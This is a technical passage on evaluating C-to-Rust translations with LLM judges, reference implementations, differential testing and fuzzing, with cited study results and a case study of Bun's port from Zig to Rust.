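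| What GPT-4 did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judged the answers directly | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem first, with the answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Solved the problem in a separate prompt, then received its solution as the reference | 3 of 20 |

When the prompt included the answers, GPT-4 often copied their mistakes into its own solution. Writing the solution separately prevents this, though the difference between six failures and three is too small to show how much it helps. CodeJudgeBench has the judge write its own program first, but the prompt already contains the two candidate programs, so it corresponds to the middle row.

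A self-written reference protects the judge from being misled, but it can't supply information the judge lacks. If the judge overlooks wraparound in the unsigned `add` function, its own version will contain a plain `a + b`, and a correct candidate with `wrapping_add` will look like a deviation. Without this reference, the judge might have checked why the candidate used the longer form.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this limit on 1,200 model answers that people had labelled for correctness. The questions came from finance and from Zheng and colleagues' chatbot benchmark. Judges graded much better on questions they could answer themselves. A judge could agree well with the human labels overall and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer. Giving judges correct references written by people largely solved the problem. A weaker judge with good references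 agreed with the human labels more than a stronger judge with model-written references did.

A good overall accuracy can hide this weakness when the judge is used to compare translators. Suppose a judge can translate 80% of the programs itself, and is right on 95% of the pairs for those programs but only 55% of the pairs for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87%. Two good translators will both succeed on most of the easy programs, so the pairs that separate them come largely from the remaining 20%, where the judge is close to guessing and the references it writes are also wrong.

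### References from a stronger model or a dataset

A stronger model can write the reference instead. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave three small Qwen3 models reference answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had them compare pairs of responses in both orders. These are the accuracies on the benchmark's reasoning questions, which mix mathematics and code:

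| Judge | No reference | With the reference | No reference, reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

The reference added nearly 9 points for the two larger models and nothing for the smallest, which apparently couldn't use it. Letting the judge reason before answering helped every model more than the reference did. For the 4B model, reasoning took about 2.5 times as much computation as the plain prompt, and adding the reference took about 1.6 times as much. The paper doesn't report results for a judge that reasons with a reference, so it can't show whether the reference would still help.

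References have a larger effect when the judge only has to check a short final answer. *VERIFYBENCH* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response. Twelve models graded the responses one at a time. Removing the reference answer from the prompt lowered the accuracy of 11 of them by 6 to 19 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

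Even with such short answers, judges rejected valid ones that looked different from the reference, often because the response listed several values in a different order or left a formula unsimplified. GPT-4o judged 97% of responses correctly when the answer was a whole number, but only 78% when it was an equation. Two programs can differ in far more ways than two equations, so judges of code probably make this mistake more often.

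### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on factual questions. They replaced each correct reference answer with a false one and told the judge to grade by the reference. An answer that matched the false reference therefore counted as correct, and the true answer counted as incorrect. These are some of the accuracies on science questions, with the false references drawn at random from answers of the same type:

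| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers matched the reference and half didn't, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. When the false reference agreed with what the judge already believed, the drop in score almost disappeared. The judges could therefore do the task, but they relied on their own knowledge over the reference.

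A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on these questions from 49 to 34 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of the four datasets, so the problem may be less severe in stronger models.

The study covers only question answering, but a similar conflict can arise with code. The faithful reference for `largest` returns 0 for an array holding −3 and −1. A judge might treat the reference as mistaken, because a function with this name would normally return −1, and prefer translation A. It might dismiss the C program for the same reason, so adding a reference doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

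### When the reference is wrong

In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiment, overriding the reference always counts as an error. In practice, a reference implementation can be faulty, and a judge may be right to override it. Hassnain found errors even in translations that had passed their makers' checks. A judge told to always follow the reference will repeat such errors.

A reference does the most harm when it shares errors with one of the translators. In the earlier example, the candidate is correct on 90% of programs and the baseline on 80%, their errors are independent, and the true win rate is 0.55. Suppose a team makes its references by correcting the baseline's translations, but misses the errors in 5% of programs. A judge that follows the references perfectly will prefer the baseline on all of these programs, although the candidate is correct on 90% of them. The measured win rate then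 falls to about 0.50, the same as if the two translators were equally good.

Asking the judge for an input on which the candidate and the reference give different results makes such cases easier to catch. Someone can then check that input against the source program.

### The reference as the opponent

Some evaluations use the reference as the baseline, which changes what the win rate means. If the judge is asked which program behaves correctly and the reference is correct, the candidate can tie or lose but never win. With ties counted as half a win, a candidate that is correct on 90% of programs then has a true win rate of 0.45, and a perfect one has 0.50. Any win the judge reports is either a mistake or a sign that the reference is wrong. If the judge is asked which program is better Rust, the candidate can win, and the win rate measures how it compares with the expert who wrote the reference.

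In another design, the judge picks which of two outputs is closer to the reference. In *CPP-UT-Bench*, Bhargava, Ghosh and Dutta (2024) had models write unit tests for C++ code and asked GPT-4o-mini which of two outputs was more aligned with the project's own tests. Llama 3 70B won 76.3% of its comparisons with the 8B version. But the output closer to the reference isn't necessarily better, since a set of tests can cover different cases from the project's own and be just as useful. Bhargava and colleagues note that the results agree with general benchmarks, which supports the ranking of the models but is weak evidence for the individual verdicts.

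For translations, this wording would favour the candidate that more closely resembles the reference. With the reference for `largest` given above, the answer would almost certainly be A.

### When the source program is already in the prompt

In these experiments, a judge without a reference had only a question or an English description. A judge of translations also has the source program, which already specifies most of the behaviour that a reference would show.

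Tong and Zhang's analysis of CodeJudge's errors gives some idea of how much a source program helps. In 26% of the cases, the judge misunderstood the requirements, and in 21% it demanded error handling that the task often didn't need. A source program should prevent many of these errors. In the other 53%, the judge misread the logic of the code, and it could misread the source program too. Tong and Zhang report examining 600 errors, but the percentages match 14, 11 and 28 cases out of 53, so they may come from a much smaller sample.

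A reference in the target language can still show how a feature of one language carries over to the other, for example by using `wrapping_add` for unsigned addition. It also provides an example of good style in the target language, which the source program can't.

However, a reference is more specific than the source program where the source allows several outcomes. After a signed overflow, for example, the Rust may wrap or panic, but the reference has to do one or the other. A judge could then mark down a translation that makes the other choice. The prompt can reduce this risk by stating which program takes priority:

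```
The C program defines the required behaviour.
The reference is one acceptable Rust translation of it.
Count a difference from the reference as a fault only if
the C program does not allow it.
```

None of the studies of translated code described earlier measures what a reference adds for a judge that already has the source program. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the human raters had a reference and the model judges didn't, so the results can't separate the reference's effect from other differences between people and models. CodeJudge's gain of 7 to 20 points therefore doesn't predict the gain for translation, which is probably smaller.

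A team could measure the effect fairly simply by giving a judge the same pairs with and without a reference, always including the source program, and comparing both sets of verdicts with test results. If the reference corrected 8% of the verdicts and made another 3% wrong, about 340 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in accuracy. The pairs should include correct translations that look different from the reference, because a reference is most likely to make a judge reject those.

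## Judging compared with running tests

Most experiments on judges treat test results as the right answers. But a passed test shows only that a translation gives the expected output on one input. It doesn't show how the program behaves on other inputs or how readable the code is. A judge reads all of the code, including parts that no test runs, but it can misread them. Because the two methods fail in different ways, each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

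Passing many tests supports a stronger conclusion if the inputs are random. When a translation matches its source program on all n random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of the inputs from the same generator. After 1,000 matches, that limit is 0.3%. The limit doesn't cover inputs that real users supply but the generator rarely produces.

### Differential testing step by step

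For an array of negative numbers, the C function `largest` returns 0, while its idiomatic Rust translation A returns the largest of them. Differential testing can find this fault by comparing the two outputs. The core of the test is short:

```rust
extern "C" {
    #[link_name = "largest"]
    fn c_largest(xs: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32;
}

fn same_result(xs: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let from_c = unsafe { c_largest(xs.as_ptr(), xs.len()) };
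    from_c == largest(xs)
}
```

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Compile the C function and link it into a Rust test program. The `extern` block uses Rust's foreign function interface, which lets Rust call C.
2. Generate an array of integers.
3. Pass the array to both functions, as a pointer and a length for C and as a slice for Rust.
4. Compare the return values. If only one of the functions crashes or never finishes, count that as a difference too.
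5. If the results differ, run the C again with a sanitizer, a tool that reports undefined behaviour as it happens. Discard the input if the sanitizer reports any, and otherwise keep it as a counterexample.
6. Repeat until a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

A fuzzer automates step 2 by generating many inputs, often favouring those that reach new parts of the code. The translator in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) compiles the Rust, checks it with Clippy, then fuzzes both programs for a fixed time. It counts the translation as a success if fuzzing finds no counterexample, so a shorter time limit can only raise the success rate.

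The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. Suppose each element is equally likely to be negative or not. If every array has 20 elements, only about one in a million is entirely negative, so 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss the fault in translation A. If lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 9% of arrays reveal the fault, and 100 tests will almost certainly find it.

Tests run only on a release build would also miss the overflow panic in the plain `a + b` version of unsigned `add`.

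### What makes the comparison difficult

Without step 5, some harmless differences look like faults. *Translating C To Rust* (2024) examined 31 translations written by people, who reported that their Rust passed the tests they had created. When the researchers fuzzed the programs, 27 of them behaved differently from the C on more than half of the new tests. All 31 contained logical differences, but some of the mismatches arose because the C's behaviour was undefined and Rust stopped safely, or because the two languages' standard libraries format and encode text differently.

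Testing a translation against the original program requires a definition of "the same" input and output. Okhravi and colleagues compare the standard output, the error output and the return code, and for a library also the state it exposes to its caller. Even simple numbers can differ, since C's `printf("%f", 0.5)` prints `0.500000` and Rust's `println!("{}", 0.5)` prints `0.5`. This difference is a fault if another program reads the output and requires six decimals.

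The test system also has to extract the code from a model's reply, which may contain explanations. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that their extraction method changed measured accuracy by a relative average of about 53%, although the translations were the same.

Data types cause the most trouble. An array of integers passes easily between C and Rust, but a structure full of pointers may have no direct equivalent. The translator FLOURINE, described in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (2024), has a fuzzer that writes each Rust value as JSON text and rebuilds it as a C value, matching fields by name. In *RustAssure* (2025), researchers ran this fuzzer on 20 faulty translated functions. It detected one fault, and the other 19 runs didn't finish, mostly because the fuzzer didn't support an argument's type.

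Such failures can also count against correct code. Of 31 functions that FLOURINE had translated, only 10 passed its fuzzing, because the fuzzer crashed. RustAssure could show that 25 of the 31 were equivalent to the originals by using symbolic testing, which runs both programs on symbols that stand for many possible inputs at once.

Zhou and colleagues link each translated function into the original C program in place of the C version and run the program's own tests, so they don't need to generate inputs for single functions. Idiomatic Rust functions take different types from the C versions, so a language model writes a wrapper that converts the arguments and results. An error in the wrapper can make a correct translation fail the tests.

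A broken check may also pass everything. Hassnain examined 90 recorded passes from VERT, a translator that uses a tool called Kani to check all inputs up to a certain size. The check did not reach the statement that compares the two programs in any of them. Across the eleven translators in the study, such checks had accepted 86 defective translations. A simple safeguard is to deliberately put a fault into the translation and confirm that the check then fails.

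### Running decompiled code

In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) applied execution-based scoring to decompilers, which translate machine-level code back into a higher-level form. They tested a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLM Compiler.

A tool named Csmith first generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum over its intermediate values. The researchers compiled each program, had the model decompile the result, compiled the model's output and ran it. The translation counts as correct if its checksum matches the original's:

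semantic score = programs with the correct checksum / programs tested

They did this once for unoptimised machine code and once for heavily optimised code:

| Outcome | Unoptimised | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Output didn't compile | 458 | 105 |
| Program crashed or ran too long | 26 | 12 |
| Wrong checksum | 202 | 264 |
| Correct checksum | 338 | 643 |
| Semantic score | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The paper appears to have swapped the columns for compilation errors and wrong checksums, because only the arrangement above adds up to 1,024 programs in each column. With this arrangement, most of the gap between 0.33 and 0.63 comes from code that didn't compile, since 60% and 70% of the outputs that did compile were correct, respectively. Two rule-based decompilers scored 0.

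The researchers then checked whether text similarity could have predicted these results. For every output that compiled, they compared its assembly code with the original. The correlation between similarity and a correct checksum ranged from −0.127 to 0.354, which they describe as negligible. The highest correlation was for CodeBLEU on optimised code, where correct programs averaged 0.80 and wrong ones 0.75. The correlation for ordinary BLEU reached only 0.18.

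A correlation of 0.354 is weak but positive. The similarity scores here are also unusual because they compare recompiled assembly with its original, whereas BLEU normally compares a translation with a reference implementation.

### Test suites that accept wrong code

Benchmark tests can pass incorrect programs. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded the HumanEval benchmark's test suite about 80-fold and showed that the original tests had overstated how often models' code was correct.

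In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent has to fix a reported issue in a Python project. The projects' developers wrote the benchmark's tests to check one particular fix. Yu and colleagues strengthened these tests in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the old tests never ran. Then a model wrote wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to reject them.

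The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The best agent dropped from first place to fifth, as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code has to convert a password to text before handing it to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues first inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests tied to details of the official fix, and revised or removed those tests. OpenAI also warns that tests written by developers may check for one specific change when other solutions are equally valid.

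For translations, the source program supplies the expected outputs, so the main remaining problem is coverage. Translating the old tests along with the program doesn't fully preserve coverage. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), three coding agents converted C++ test suites to Rust. Overall, the new suites caught about as many deliberately inserted faults as the old ones, but they covered fewer edge cases in 58% of project-by-project comparisons.

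Test suites that the agents wrote from the finished Rust alone nearly always did better. But without the C++, an agent has to work out the correct output from the translation itself, so it may write tests that treat a fault as expected behaviour.

A safer method is to write new inputs and take the expected outputs from the source program. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) did this with tests that the translator never saw. On average, these tests ran 79% of the lines of the translated Rust, leaving about a fifth unchecked.

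### Working code that maintainers reject

Code that passes good tests can still be unfit to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Even after adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem.

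The result shows that a patch can pass its test suite and still be unacceptable, but it doesn't show how often current models write unacceptable code. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

### Screening translations one at a time

A judge could screen translations before anyone uses them, accepting some and rejecting others. Suppose that 90% of 1,000 translations are correct, and the judge is right 80% of the time on correct and incorrect ones alike:

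| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong translations | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 accepted translations, 97% are correct, but only 80 of the 260 rejected ones (31%) are incorrect. Most rejections are mistakes because correct translations outnumber incorrect ones nine to one.

How useful this is depends on what happens to the rejected code. If a person reviews it, they read 260 translations instead of 1,000 and can find 80 of the 100 faults. If the system discards it, the team loses a fifth of its good translations. The share of rejections that are justified falls further as translators improve, to only about 8% when 98% of translations are correct.

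### When tests and judges disagree

Now suppose that the team also runs tests, which pass every correct translation and reject 70% of the wrong ones. If the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the 1,000 translations divide as follows:

| Tests | Judge | Number | Wrong among them | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | accepts | 726 | 6 | The translation is correct, or both methods missed a rare fault |
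| pass | rejects | 204 | 24 | The judge is mistaken or objects to the style, or the tests lack an input that reveals the fault |
| fail | accepts | 14 | 14 | The judge missed the fault |
| fail | rejects | 56 | 56 | The fault is real, though the judge may have rejected the code for another reason |

Tests also reject some correct code, so a test failure that the judge disputes is worth checking. The cause may be an overly strict test or a crash in the test system, as with FLOURINE's fuzzer. Rejection of correct code seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue.

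When the tests pass but the judge rejects the translation, running both programs on an input from the judge's response can settle the disagreement. The team can then add any counterexample to its tests.

### Testing first and judging afterwards

Tests usually take less compute than a judge model, so many systems run them first. The repair agent in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) checks that the test that revealed the bug now passes. A judge model then assesses the patch's quality, a wider set of automatic tests follows, and a person reviews the result.

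In the example above, tests alone raise the share of correct translations from 90% to 96.8%, and adding the judge raises it to 99.2% but also discards 180 correct translations. The 99.2% figure is probably too high, because faults that the tests miss are likely to be hard for a judge to detect as well.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured judges on exactly such faults. They collected 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. By the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a further check of each label, 55 were wrong. The reviewers were Claude models that could read the whole project, write their own tests and run them. An effort setting controls how much work a model does before answering. These are the results for the strongest and the cheapest model:

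| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Correct among accepted, if 16.7% are wrong | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% | 87.5% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% | 91.2% | $0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low | 78% | 6% | 85.7% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% | 89.7% | $0.008 |

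The SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7% of passing Django patches. At that rate, using the best reviewer lowers the share of wrong patches among accepted ones from 16.7% to 8.8%. This reviewer misses far more faults than the hypothetical judge in the screening example, but it seldom rejects a correct patch, so about two thirds of the patches it rejects are wrong.

The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. A model checked the 55 wrong patches and concluded that, for 32 of them, the reported issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. The reviewers didn't have the official fix, so they could reasonably accept such patches. A judge of translations could check the required behavior by running the source program, but nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

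Opus also appeared to have memorized many of the official fixes in training. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced 67% of the fix's changed lines that weren't already in that text. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that relied on memorized fixes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder patches may explain part of that difference.

### Models that look for counterexamples

Some translation systems use a second model to write tests that expose errors in the first model's translation. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), one agent writes a fuzzer to compare the C and Rust programs and keeps revising it to find new mismatches, which the translating agent fixes.

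Wang, Gu and colleagues use the idea to train TRAIL, which translates C to Rust using notes drawn from its own failures. A note might describe how to convert a C text buffer that ends in a zero byte. An agent called the Challenger writes a small C program on which the note's advice might fail, together with tests for the Rust version. TRAIL confirms that the C program runs, then translates it and runs the tests. If the translation fails, another agent revises the note, and the revision is kept only if TRAIL then passes the same challenge.

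Across three underlying models, TRAIL's rate of correct translations was on average 15.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest rival based on a language model. This gain comes from the complete training method, so we can't attribute all of it to the Challenger. Test results still determine each verdict, so a mistake by the Challenger wastes time but doesn't directly change the verdict.

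Reading and running code seem to complement each other. Shen, Zhang and Wang cite earlier work in which verifiers that run code and verifiers that only read it worked best together.

### Choosing among translations that pass

A judge can also choose among several translations of the same program that have all passed the tests. False rejections matter much less here, because another candidate is usually available. With the judge from the screening example and five translations that each have a 90% chance of being correct, a random pick from those the judge accepts is correct 97% of the time. The judge rejects all five only about once in 800 programs.

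This calculation assumes that the five translations fail independently. But a model that misunderstands a C function will often make the same mistake in all five, so choosing among them doesn't help. SwiftTrans comes closest to this use, with a trained judge that picks one of ten translations. No published study seems to report the gain from ranking translations that have already passed the tests.

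When comparing translations with a baseline, a team can use differential testing to decide every pair in which only one translation passes, and use the judge for the rest. If both pass, the judge compares their quality. Reporting the test results and the judge's results separately prevents a preference for tidy code from being mistaken for an advantage in correctness.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

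The port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, is an example of these checks working together on a large translation. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer ported it to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

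The port relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so they ran on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after the suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

Judges reviewed the code before it could run. Two other instances of Claude examined each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In an early trial on three files, they also checked that the Rust behaved the same way as the Zig. One reviewer noticed that the program freed memory while another library was still using it, an error the Rust compiler had accepted. Sumner also read much of the code alongside the original.

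At least one test failed because the Rust port was better than the Zig version. The test checked that Bun gave an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which had been too deep for the Zig version. The Rust version used less memory for each level and could read the file.

By July 2026, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside an assertion added a file to a list. Zig runs that line in every build, but Rust's `debug_assert!` removes it from release builds, so the fault appeared only in release builds.

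Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used up to 2,048. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. A test would need a huge project to reveal this fault, but a reader could have noticed it from a comment that described the value as a stand-in.

Sumner doesn't report how many faults the tests and the reviewers each found, so we can't tell from this case how much the judges contributed. After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers continuously, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. The Rust version came out on August 20, 2026. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that every change to Bun now also has to pass 1,517 additional tests from Node.js, the older program whose behaviour Bun aims to reproduce.
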